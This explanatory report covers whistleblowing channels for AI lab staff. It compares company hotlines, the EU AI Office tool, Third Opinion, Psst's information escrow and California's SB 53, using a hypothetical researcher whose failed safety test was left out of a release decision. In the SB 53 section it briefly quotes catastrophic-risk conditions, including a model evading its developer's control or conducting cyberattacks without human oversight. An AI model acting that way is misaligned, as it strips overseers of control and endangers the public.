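Suppose the researcher whose failed test never reached the people deciding on a release reports it through a hotline like OpenAI's. An outside contractor usually supplies the web form and phone line. Anthropic uses NAVEX, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), while OpenAI and Meta use a product from EQS, a German firm. The contractor's system gives the researcher the usual case number and password, then sends the report to the company, but the contractor doesn't investigate it.

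Hotlines don't usually check whether the person reporting is an employee. Anyone with the link to Anthropic's form can open it, so staff can report from a personal device or after they have left, but outsiders can also file reports. The company has to judge from the contents whether the writer is an insider, and it can't ask follow-up questions if the writer loses the password or never logs in again.

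Somebody at the company then decides what kind of report it is. This choice may matter more than any later step at OpenAI, whose *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets out two quite different procedures. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or company policy. For an AI safety concern, compliance staff and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation".

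The researcher's report could count as either misconduct or a safety concern. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, but lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework (its rules for managing severe risks) as an example of a safety concern. An investigation would need to establish whether somebody left out the test result on purpose, but compliance staff have to pick a procedure before they know. If they choose the safety concern review, the researcher also loses the promise of an update within 30 days, which OpenAI makes only for misconduct. OpenAI instead promises to tell the researcher when the review is over.

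The lighter procedure is defensible because many safety concerns are disagreements about how much risk to accept, and people would become very guarded if every such disagreement led to an investigation of their conduct. But the researcher is making a factual claim, which the test log could settle.

If the report goes to an investigator, that person will typically come from OpenAI's compliance, employee relations, security or security legal team. OpenAI promises to rule out conflicts of interest first, but doesn't explain who decides what counts as one. A security investigator is an awkward choice for a report with documents attached, since OpenAI's list of misconduct includes leaking to the media and taking company documents outside its IT system without legal protection. An employee might reasonably worry that the investigator will also want to know how they got the test log.

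Lawyers pose another problem. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and don't have to pass complaints to the government. AIWI also notes that OpenAI hasn't ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over its discussions of a report. If the researcher later sued for retaliation, the company might be able to withhold records showing what managers knew. AIWI welcomed the compliance team's larger role in the 2026 policy but couldn't tell how independent the team was of lawyers, HR and executives.

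Under OpenAI's procedure, the investigator discusses a finding with HR and others who need to know, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. A manager has to be involved at some point because someone with authority must act on the finding. But that manager may have wanted the release to go ahead, or may have approved the summary with the missing result. A correct finding can then lead to nothing more than a reminder to write better summaries. The researcher needs a retest or a delay, and a reprimand three months after the release would not be a substitute.

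The last step is telling the person who reported the concern what happened. Companies often say little, because the accused has a right to privacy and the outcome may be confidential. An anonymous reporter who hears only that the case is closed can't tell a proper investigation from a dismissive one. OpenAI promises to be as open about the outcome of a misconduct case as privacy and the law allow, but AIWI found no right of appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome. OpenAI may also ask some reporters, 30 to 45 days after a case closes, whether anyone has retaliated against them. It mentions this follow-up for cases such as harassment and discrimination, but not for safety concerns.

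### Whether more reports mean fewer lawsuits

The main evidence that hotlines benefit companies comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, a 2020 paper by accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They obtained NAVEX's records of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. They compared how heavily each company's staff used the hotline with the fines and lawsuits the company later faced, adjusting for differences such as company size. A higher volume of reports was associated with "fewer and lower amounts of government fines and material lawsuits", as the paper is quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*.

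Stubben and Welch reported figures for an earlier version of this result in Harvard Business Review in 2018. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

The number of reports a hotline receives depends on how many problems there are and how willing people are to report them. A quiet hotline is therefore not necessarily good news, and a doubling of reports does not necessarily mean that conduct has got worse. Suppose one company has 500 problems in a year and staff report 10% of them, while another has 100 and staff report half. Both hotlines receive 50 reports. The paper's result suggests that differences in willingness explain much of the variation in report numbers between companies.

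The paper doesn't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Nobody assigned companies at random to have busy hotlines, and a well-run company will probably have both staff who trust the hotline and fewer reasons for anyone to sue. Adjusting for size and profitability doesn't remove this problem, because management quality is hard to measure. Every company in the data paid for NAVEX's service, so the paper compares heavy with light hotline use and provides no evidence about companies without a hotline.

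Even if hotlines reduce lawsuits, it may not be because they reduce harm. An early report could help a company's lawyers settle a dispute before it reaches court, or keep better records in case it does. The outcome that matters most for an AI lab is a rare disaster, and three years of lawsuits are a poor measure of how close a company came to one.

### Wells Fargo's ethics line

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, received many reports through its reporting system during a scandal in the 2010s. Under pressure to meet sales targets, its staff opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. In September 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties.

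In 2017, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reviewed its own failure to stop this. It found that its examiners had known by early 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the bank's sales incentives. When the examiners raised the number with the head of retail banking, she attributed it to a culture that encouraged complaints and dealt with them. The reviewers found no sign that the examiners had looked further. A large number of reports is a good sign only if somebody investigates them and fixes the problems they find, a condition that a quick reading of Stubben and Welch could miss.

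Some of the people who complained lost their jobs. Bill Bado told CNNMoney in 2016 that he had called the ethics line and emailed HR in September 2013 about orders to open fake accounts. The bank dismissed him eight days after the email, citing lateness. Several other former employees told CNNMoney similar stories. As with OpenAI's dismissals, the timing is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it.

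Officials with access to both sides' evidence later ruled in favor of some of the complainants. In April 2017 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that handles many retaliation complaints, ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a former manager in the Los Angeles area and pay him about $5.4 million. He had lost his job in 2010 after telling his superiors and the ethics line that he suspected two bankers he supervised of fraud. In 2022 OSHA ordered the bank to pay more than $22 million to a senior manager in the Chicago area who had also used the ethics line before being fired in 2019. Employers can contest such orders before a judge, and Wells Fargo said it would contest the first.

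The bank's independent directors published an investigation in April 2017. The law firm they hired did not find a pattern of retaliation against staff who complained about sales practices, but it described its review of this question as limited. So the evidence is stronger for retaliation in particular cases than for a policy of punishing callers. Even a handful of cases may be enough to discourage employees from calling, because they will remember the colleague who lost a job in eight days and the manager who won only after seven years.

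AIWI cites figures suggesting that internal reporting is dangerous in general. Of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, 95% involved people who had first reported inside the company. But about 75% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had also reported internally first, so internal reporters would make up about three-quarters of the retaliation cases even if internal and external reporting were equally risky. The rest of the gap exists because an employer can't punish somebody for a report it doesn't know about. The figures are therefore a reason for caution about reporting internally under one's own name, but they are much weaker evidence about an anonymous hotline, unless the report's contents identify its author.

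### What the frontier labs promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and expanded it from three pages to thirteen in January 2026. Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025. AIWI found at the start of 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still hadn't published theirs, so outsiders depend on codes of conduct and on what the companies have told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI below come mainly from their answers to the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) survey, and both companies may have changed their rules since.

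| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with replies | Yes, with replies | Yes, with technical protections | Yes, but no stated technical protections |
| Recipients | Compliance, managers, HR, legal | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Compliance, legal, HR, an outside party | Managers, HR, legal |
| Subjects | Law, company policy, any good-faith safety concern | Breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Law, its safety framework, wider safety concerns | Breaches of law |
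| Independence | Conflict check for misconduct, informal review for safety | Choice of recipient, and a board member if the report is about the officer | Staff can investigate senior managers without approval | Staff can investigate senior managers without approval |
| Promised feedback | Misconduct: reply in 2 business days, update in 30 days. Safety: notice when the review ends | Prompt investigation, no stated deadline | Reply in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 | No deadlines |
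| Published outcomes | None | None regularly, but possible notice of serious cases | None | None |

The row on independence deserves some suspicion. In 2025 all four companies told the Future of Life Institute that the people handling reports could investigate senior management and bring in outside experts without anyone's approval. This was the most favourable answer available, and a company could tick it whether or not it was true. The institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave no company more than 3 out of 10 for its investigation process, and gave every company zero for appeals and for measuring whether its system worked.

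These scores also have problems. Google DeepMind said that it acknowledged reports within seven days and gave a final outcome within 90, and that the person who made the report could go to regulators if it missed a deadline. Yet Google scored zero for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 for giving feedback within three months. The graders may have wanted to see the deadlines in a document. That would be fair, but a low score could then reflect secrecy as much as a bad procedure.

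Anthropic's arrangements show how hard it is to keep people from investigating their own decisions. The Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports that the company has broken its safety policy, and also approves decisions to develop and release models under that policy. If the researcher worked at Anthropic, a report about the missing test result might go to the person who had approved the release. Under the December 2025 policy, a report about the officer's conduct went to the company's president. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* improves on this by letting staff choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. It also requires that a board member be among the recipients of any report about the officer's conduct.

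The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not investigators substantiated them. This is a safeguard because an executive who closes a case too quickly has to account for it to the directors. If investigators substantiate a report that involves a serious safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly but can choose whether to tell the public.

Another of Anthropic's rules protects anonymity, largely as a side effect. The company shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, partly so that they can object if the published version leaves out something important. An employee who objects anonymously has an anonymity set of at least 200, compared with four for the researcher with the failed test. Labs could probably share safety results with more staff, which would make it safer to report them but also easier to leak them.

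The policy's main weakness is its narrow scope. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and other, unpublished policies cover the rest. Anthropic also has an emergency system for incidents of harmful use and a forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it describes only the channel for breaches as anonymous. That channel wasn't built for an employee's concern that the safety policy itself is too weak.

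OpenAI accepts almost any safety concern but promises less about what happens next. It also protects reporters' identities better in some places than in others. In the European Union, OpenAI needs a reporter's explicit consent to reveal their identity beyond authorised staff, unless the law requires disclosure. Under its main policy, OpenAI promises only to limit names to people who need to know them. In South Korea, it may need to confirm the identity of anyone who reports harassment.

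xAI promises the least. By its own account, its policy explicitly covered only breaches of law, which would exclude most of the dangers that worry safety researchers. The company has stated that its staff can warn government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but a failed test some months before a release may not seem imminent to anyone. xAI didn't answer the institute's 2026 survey.

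Meta has an Integrity Line and a code of conduct that forbids retaliation. The code refers to a separate whistleblower policy, but the Future of Life Institute couldn't find a public copy. By July 2026 the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable but argued that the company's behaviour undermined it. Meta had used a non-disparagement agreement to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir, and she could owe $50,000 for each breach. A hotline policy wouldn't normally protect a public disclosure like her book, but staff may not make that distinction when they decide how far to trust the company.

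Victoria Woodall, a senior sales employee at Google in London, reported a manager whom the company later sacked for gross misconduct. She then lost her job in a restructuring and claimed retaliation. Google denied this, and an employment judge dismissed her claims. If the judge was right, Google acted on her report and didn't punish her for it, but her colleagues still saw her report a manager and then lose her job.

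Microsoft isn't among the nine companies in the index. Under its code of conduct, staff can report breaches of law or company policy anonymously, online or by phone. The compliance team that handles these reports is part of the legal department, so Microsoft has the conflict of interest that OpenAI has tried to reduce.

### The campaign to publish the policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish first their whistleblowing policies and then their results. Its assessments are detailed and it consults outside scholars, but it is an advocate, not a neutral auditor. The Future of Life Institute isn't fully separate from AIWI, which lists it among the campaign's supporters.

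AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy. AIWI judged that the 2026 version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical, and called it the most comprehensive policy any frontier lab had published. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when the recommendations arrived, so it is hard to know how much the campaign achieved. AIWI counted the new deadlines among the major improvements, which seems a little generous because they don't apply to safety concerns. AIWI still advises staff with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before using any company's internal channel.

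AIWI's founder told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on the grounds that these could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic publicly supported California's law. That concern doesn't apply to publishing a policy, because a description of who reads a complaint and how soon they reply gives a competitor nothing useful.

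Publishing a whistleblowing policy lets employees read it at home without anyone knowing. AIWI quotes an insider who found it uncomfortable to ask about the company's procedures, and a former insider told the group that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing.

A written policy can't show how a company treats the people who use its reporting system, and no frontier lab regularly publishes results from its own. Anthropic has come closest, by committing to monitor and review its system and by giving some informal figures on its use to METR, the independent evaluator. By comparison, AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. The most informative figures for a lab to publish would be how many safety reports it received, how long each took, how often a report changed a decision,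 and how many of the reporters whose names it knew still worked there a year later.

These numbers may be too small to publish safely. If a lab received three safety reports in a year and announced that one had delayed a release, everyone on that project would know which release it was and could start guessing who had complained. The lab could instead publish totals covering several years, or let an outside auditor read the individual cases and report only whether the company had handled them properly.

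## Channels run by regulators and non-profits

A regulator or non-profit doesn't answer to the managers whose decision is in question, which removes the main weakness of a company hotline. But outsiders have much less access to information. A board member who hears about a failed test can read the test log the same day, while a regulator has to ask the lab for it and a non-profit can't make the lab hand over anything. An employee who reports to an outsider also takes a bigger legal risk. Sending the log to the company's compliance team rarely breaches a confidentiality agreement, but sending it outside the company often does, and the law protects only some reports to authorities.

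Three outside services are now open to AI staff. The European AI Office takes reports that it can investigate, Third Opinion puts an insider's questions to independent experts, and Psst stores concerns in a digital safe. None publishes how many people have used it, but low numbers wouldn't necessarily mean the services had failed. Karl Koch, founder of AIWI, the non-profit behind Third Opinion, estimated in a 2025 podcast interview (The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*) that a few thousand people worldwide are placed to notice the most serious problems. He said the number who end up raising one outside their company could be in the dozens.

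### Reporting to the European AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025 to people with a professional connection to those developers. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as people with such a connection.

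Suppose our researcher reports the missing test result to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the researcher can write in any EU language, attach documents, and use a secure inbox to answer follow-up questions without giving a name. Three staff members receive all reports and need the researcher's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The AI Office has also committed to certified encryption. It aims to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. If the release is two weeks away, the researcher may know by then only that the office has received the report and can handle it.

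The European Commission runs a separate form for complaints from the general public, the *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details. An insider who used this form by mistake would give up their anonymity.

The AI Office can investigate only suspected breaches of the AI Act, although it also invites information about "other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Still, the Act covers some of the dangers that US whistleblower laws miss, because it requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks. A developer might breach that duty by leaving a failed cyberattack test out of a release decision. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* explains that the office's remit extends to AI products available in the EU. A model that a Californian lab uses only internally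 may therefore fall outside that remit.

Within that remit, the office has had considerable powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and have a model taken off the market, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the unit responsible has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the office sent to developers on 24 August. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

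A precise tip is especially valuable to such a small unit because its staff then know which document to ask for. But if they ask the lab for one test log, managers will realise that somebody has talked and can narrow the search to the four people who saw the result. The AI Office could hide which test it is interested in by requesting every safety test for that model, but its staff would then have more to read and the lab would probably take longer to answer.

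Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 from "a company blog post", as Gao reports. The whistleblower tool had been open for eight months by then. Perhaps no insider used it to report the break-in, but the AI Office would have had to keep any tip confidential, so Benifei might not have known about one.

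Staff may also doubt that reporting is worth the trouble. Koch said in the podcast interview that every respondent to AIWI's survey of lab insiders had little or no confidence that a government would understand their concern or act on it. AIWI had recruited many of them through its own network, and they answered before the tool existed. The tool could change some of their minds, since respondents also strongly supported having one dedicated place to report.

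Staff in the United States can use the tool, but the AI Office can't protect them from retaliation, so they have to rely on its promise of confidentiality. AIWI considers the written safeguards strong, but it helped draft the channel's policies. It also says it can't verify how the safeguards work in practice.

### An expert opinion without the secrets

Many employees aren't sure they have anything to report. About half the respondents to AIWI's survey had little confidence in their ability to judge risks. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, was in a similar position when he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. He thought the testing programme was too small and the safety measures ineffective, so he consulted friends who worked on AI safety. He then went to OpenAI's board and, by his account, lost his place in the programme for doing so. Labenz has since donated to AIWI,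 so he isn't a neutral judge of its work, but his story shows why someone might want independent advice before escalating.

AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched Third Opinion in December 2024, according to OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024). AIWI's *Third Opinion* illustrates the process with an invented employee called Tom, who wonders whether his lab should publish its model evaluations:

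1. Tom submits the question from his own computer through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. He receives a login and has to check back for replies, because AIWI doesn't store an email address for him.
2. AIWI's staff hold an anonymous call with him. They turn his question into several more useful ones, such as which factors should decide whether a lab publishes its evaluations and what other labs have done.
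3. Tom and the staff choose independent researchers, who must agree to keep the questions confidential before they see them.
4. The answers arrive over about three weeks, and Tom can send follow-up questions. He uses what he learns to argue for a change of policy inside his team.

AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity. It doesn't check that Tom works at a lab or ask which one. It needs to know only what type of organisation he works for, so that it can find experts without a conflict of interest. An impostor would gain little more than free advice, so proof of employment matters much less than it does for a service that passes on accusations.

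A question that leaves out confidential information gets a more general answer. For example, the researcher could ask whether the people approving a release should always see a failed safety test, even after managers have added protections. An expert could say yes, but couldn't tell whether this test was sound. AIWI advises users to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could identify its source. If only four people saw the result, the researcher would have to leave out most of the details.

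A researcher who is still worried can consult a lawyer. AIWI refers people to organisations whose legal advice is privileged, so a court usually can't force the lawyer to reveal it. Where the law allows, AIWI can also introduce the experts to those organisations. The researcher may then be able to discuss the test itself, with technical help that most whistleblower lawyers lack.

### How an information escrow works

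Someone willing to support a colleague's complaint may still not want to make the first one. If everyone waits for somebody else, nobody complains, even when several people would have complained together. *Information Escrows* (Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, 2012) proposes that a neutral third party hold each complaint under seal and forward it only after receiving an agreed number of complaints about the same person.

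Callisto, a non-profit that began working with American colleges in 2015, applied this idea to sexual assault. A student could record what had happened and ask the system to send the report only if another student named the same attacker. In a later version, a match put each student in touch with a legal adviser instead of automatically alerting the college.

Suppose a similar escrow for AI staff has a threshold of two matching accounts. The researcher deposits an account of the missing test result in the first week, and nobody at the lab hears about it. Three weeks later, a colleague who also saw the result makes a deposit without knowing about the researcher's. The operator finds that the two accounts match and opens both, so the lab faces two witnesses and neither had to come forward alone.

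To see how much this helps, assume that each witness has a 5% chance of reporting alone but a 40% chance of making a sealed deposit. Assume also that witnesses decide independently, and that once the escrow exists they use nothing else. (These percentages are invented.)

| Number of witnesses | Someone reports, with no escrow | Two or more deposit, so the escrow opens | Exactly one deposits, and the report stays sealed |
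|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% | 48% |
| 4 | 19% | 52% | 35% |
| 10 | 40% | 95% | 4% |

With four witnesses, the chance that nobody deposits is 13% (0.6⁴), and the chance that exactly one does is 35% (4 × 0.4 × 0.6³). That leaves a 52% chance that the escrow opens, nearly three times the chance that somebody would have reported without it.

A lone witness is worse off because their deposit can never be matched, which removes the small chance that they would have spoken. They may even feel that they have done their duty by making the deposit. This is a serious problem at AI labs, which often restrict their most worrying test results to a few people.

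Waiting can do harm even when there are other witnesses. Suppose the researcher has made a deposit, the release is two weeks away, and each of the other three witnesses has a 5% chance per week of making one too. The chance that at least one of them makes a deposit before the release is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. In nearly three cases out of four, the lab would release the model while the warning was still sealed.

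An escrow could let depositors set a date on which their report opens with or without a match. That would prevent a warning from staying sealed past a release, but a researcher who chose this option would risk being the only one to speak.

### Psst's digital safe

Psst, the non-profit for which a Harvard lab built employment checks, runs an escrow for technology and government workers. It began accepting submissions on Donald Trump's inauguration day in January 2025, according to Columbia Journalism Review (2025). Trapp reports that Ed Pierson, a Psst board member who blew the whistle on Boeing's 737 MAX, believes a collective approach like this could have saved lives.

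A user makes an encrypted deposit in the Safe. If it matches somebody else's, the user can choose to have it decrypted and sent to Psst's lawyers, who give free, legally privileged advice. Those who decide to go public can get help with the press and may be able to stay anonymous. The Safe isn't meant for large collections of documents, and Psst isn't a good fit for cases involving classified information, according to AIWI. Psst warns users not to make a deposit from a work device or network.

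Finding matches is harder for Psst than it was for Callisto, which could look for two reports naming the same person. If one employee writes that managers hid a test result and another writes that the new safeguards don't work, they could be describing the same problem. Two reports of skipped testing could concern different models. Somebody has to read the deposits to tell. In the arrangement TIME describes, that person is Jennifer Gibson, Psst's co-founder and legal director, so depositors have to trust her as well as the encryption.

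Gibson has sketched a version in which a closed language model would match the reports, so that a lawyer would read a report only after another person had shared similar concerns. This would require less trust in Psst's staff. But if the model missed a match, both reports would stay sealed and nobody would notice the error.

A company could also abuse an escrow by planting a false report. If a lab suspected that somebody had made a deposit about the missing test, its security team could file a similar one and wait for a match. Checking employment wouldn't stop this, because the security team are employees too. Psst offers some protection because its matches lead to a conversation with a lawyer, who can keep the two depositors apart until it is clear who they are.

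Psst users can ask its lawyers for advice straight away, without waiting for a match. The deposit form also includes questions that help the legal team decide whether to decrypt a report and contact its author. The lawyers can't delay a release, but they can help the author choose a regulator or a journalist and decide what to leave out. With the release two weeks away, our researcher should ask for that advice immediately.

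## What whistleblower laws protect

Most whistleblower laws don't protect a warning sent to the wrong person, even if it is true and important, so a lawyer advising our researcher would want to know early on who will receive the report. When a law does apply, winning compensation or reinstatement can still take years.

### The parts of a retaliation claim

The details differ between laws, but an employee in the United States usually has to establish four things:

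- They made a protected disclosure. The employee needs a reasonable belief in what they reported, but the belief can turn out to be wrong.
- The employer knew about the disclosure, or at least suspected it.
- The employer harmed them. Dismissal and demotion clearly count. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, also lists cutting off access to company systems as an adverse action.
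- The disclosure helped to cause the harm.

Many newer laws make the last step easier by dividing the burden of proof. The employee has to show only that the report was probably a "contributing factor", meaning one reason among several. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a case under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US Supreme Court confirmed that the employee doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

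Suppose the lab dismisses the researcher for copying a test log to a personal laptop, and a jury finds that the report also contributed to the dismissal. The jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the lab would have dismissed anyone who copied the log. Under the ordinary standard of proof, which requires a probability above 50%, the lab would win. Clear and convincing evidence has no official percentage, but if the jury takes it to mean about 75%, the researcher wins. The difference matters at AI labs because they can easily cite mishandled information as the reason for a dismissal.

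### Why anonymity weakens a claim

A manager who doesn't know who made a report can't have dismissed someone for making it, so the better a channel hides the researcher, the harder it is to prove that the employer knew. A dismissal soon after a report is weak evidence by itself. If the lab dismisses, for an unrelated reason, one of the four people who saw the failed test, there is a one-in-four chance that person made the report.

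An anonymous reporter can usually prove that they wrote the report, for example by logging in with the case number and password, or by leaving a dated copy with a lawyer. Proving what the employer knew is much harder because the evidence is inside the company. It might be a message in which a manager names the researcher, or a record that the security team looked up who had opened the log. A lawsuit can force the company to hand over this evidence, but a judge may dismiss the case before then if the researcher can't show any sign that the company knew.

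Whistleblower laws often protect employees who are only suspected of disclosing information. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, forbids retaliation against someone who the employer believes has disclosed information or may do so. This also protects a colleague whom a manager suspects by mistake. SB 53, the state's newer AI law, is worded more narrowly. It forbids retaliation against an employee "for disclosing" information, so it may not cover a colleague who hasn't disclosed anything.

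Debevoise advises investigators who know a whistleblower's identity not to share it. This is good advice, since managers can't punish someone they can't identify. It also gives the company a defence if it later dismisses that person, because the manager who made the decision can truthfully deny knowing that the person made a report.

An employee can stay anonymous at first and identify themselves later if they need legal protection. If the company seems to suspect them, they could have a lawyer write to the company and say who made the report. After that, the company can't deny knowing who it was. But the disclosure can't be undone, and the letter doesn't prove what the company knew when it did any earlier harm to the employee.

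### Who and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its whistleblower rules protect only "covered employees", defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

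At a lab with 3,000 staff and a safety team of 40, SB 53 might cover those 40 and a few dozen security staff and managers. It wouldn't cover a product engineer who came across a failed test by chance. The engineer could still use section 1102.5, but only to report a violation of law. SB 53 doesn't cover contractors.

A covered employee can report two kinds of problem. One is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

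- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude a lot. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides over a year, those would be 60 separate incidents, and none would fit the three types. Falling share prices don't count as property damage. Risks from lawful federal government activity are also excluded, which would rule out many worries about military use.

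Even our researcher's case is uncertain. If the model carries out a cyberattack by working alone for hours, there is arguably no meaningful human oversight. But if a criminal directs it at every step, the risk may fall outside the definition, even though the damage would be the same. The researcher needs only reasonable cause to believe that the definition applies, but would probably want a lawyer's opinion on what "meaningful" means.

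SB 53 also covers reports that a developer has violated the law itself, with no minimum number of deaths. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results. It may not make materially misleading statements about such risks. Sayidali and colleagues mention only the catastrophic threshold when they compare SB 53 with the federal proposals, which makes SB 53 look narrower than it is.

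If the lab's framework promises that the people approving a release will see all the test results, the lab has already broken the law by withholding one from them. But if the only problem is that the lab plans to leave the result out of its public summary, the researcher may be reporting too early to be protected. SB 53 protects a report that the developer "has violated" the law, and the summary isn't due until the day of the release.

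### Recipients and the anonymous process

SB 53 protects disclosures to California's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to a person with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employees can also make these reports through the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The law doesn't list journalists, online forums or outside safety organisations among the recipients.

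SB 53 also doesn't name California's Office of Emergency Services as a protected recipient, even though the office runs a system through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. An employee who writes to the office would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency, but only if they concern a violation of law.

Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

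For the staff and concerns it covers, the law is better than OpenAI's published policy, which promises no updates during a safety review. Because directors receive a quarterly report, the managers who left out the test result can't keep the complaint from the board forever, though the lab could release the model long before the quarter ends.

If a lab opens its anonymous reporting process only to employees covered by the law, anyone who reads a report knows that its author is one of perhaps 60 people. The law doesn't require the lab to let all 3,000 staff use the same form, but doing so protects its safety team much better.

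The law also doesn't explicitly make using the process a protected disclosure. The ban on retaliation depends on who receives the report, and a general compliance officer may be neither the researcher's superior nor a covered employee. A court would probably protect the researcher anyway, since SB 53 requires courts to read it liberally. Sending the report to a named safety manager as well would still be safer, but the researcher would lose anonymity by sending it under their own name.

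### What an employee can win

SB 53 divides the burden of proof: the employee must show that whistleblowing was a contributing factor in the retaliation, and the company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. A court can award legal fees to an employee who wins. While the case continues, it can also order temporary relief, such as making the lab take the employee back, if there is reasonable cause to believe the lab broke the law. The court must consider whether the retaliation would deter other employees from speaking up, and the order stays in force even if the company appeals.

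Temporary relief may be the most valuable part of SB 53 for someone with unvested shares, because returning to the payroll may keep them vesting. But SB 53 sets no fine for retaliation. Its civil penalty of up to $1 million applies to failures such as not publishing a required document or not following the safety framework. An employee who wants damages has to rely mainly on other California laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

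### How the bill became narrower

Amendments in September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to a floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also limited several types of critical safety incident to cases where someone had suffered harm, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A requirement for independent audits from 2030, which would have given the state a way to learn of problems without relying on employees, was dropped too. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late changes for narrowing who qualifies and weakening safeguards.

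California's new AI law gives safety staff a protected route to the Attorney General and a monthly reply from their employer, so "illusion" is too strong a word for it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights. But removing contractors from its protections was a real loss, because labs rely on outsiders for some of their testing.

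Three business groups, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for a narrow law in a letter that the floor analysis reproduces. They said existing law drew a clear line by tying protection to illegal acts. Researchers working on new technology often disagree about what counts as a risk, and the groups considered "specific and substantial danger" too subjective for a company to know which reports the law protects.

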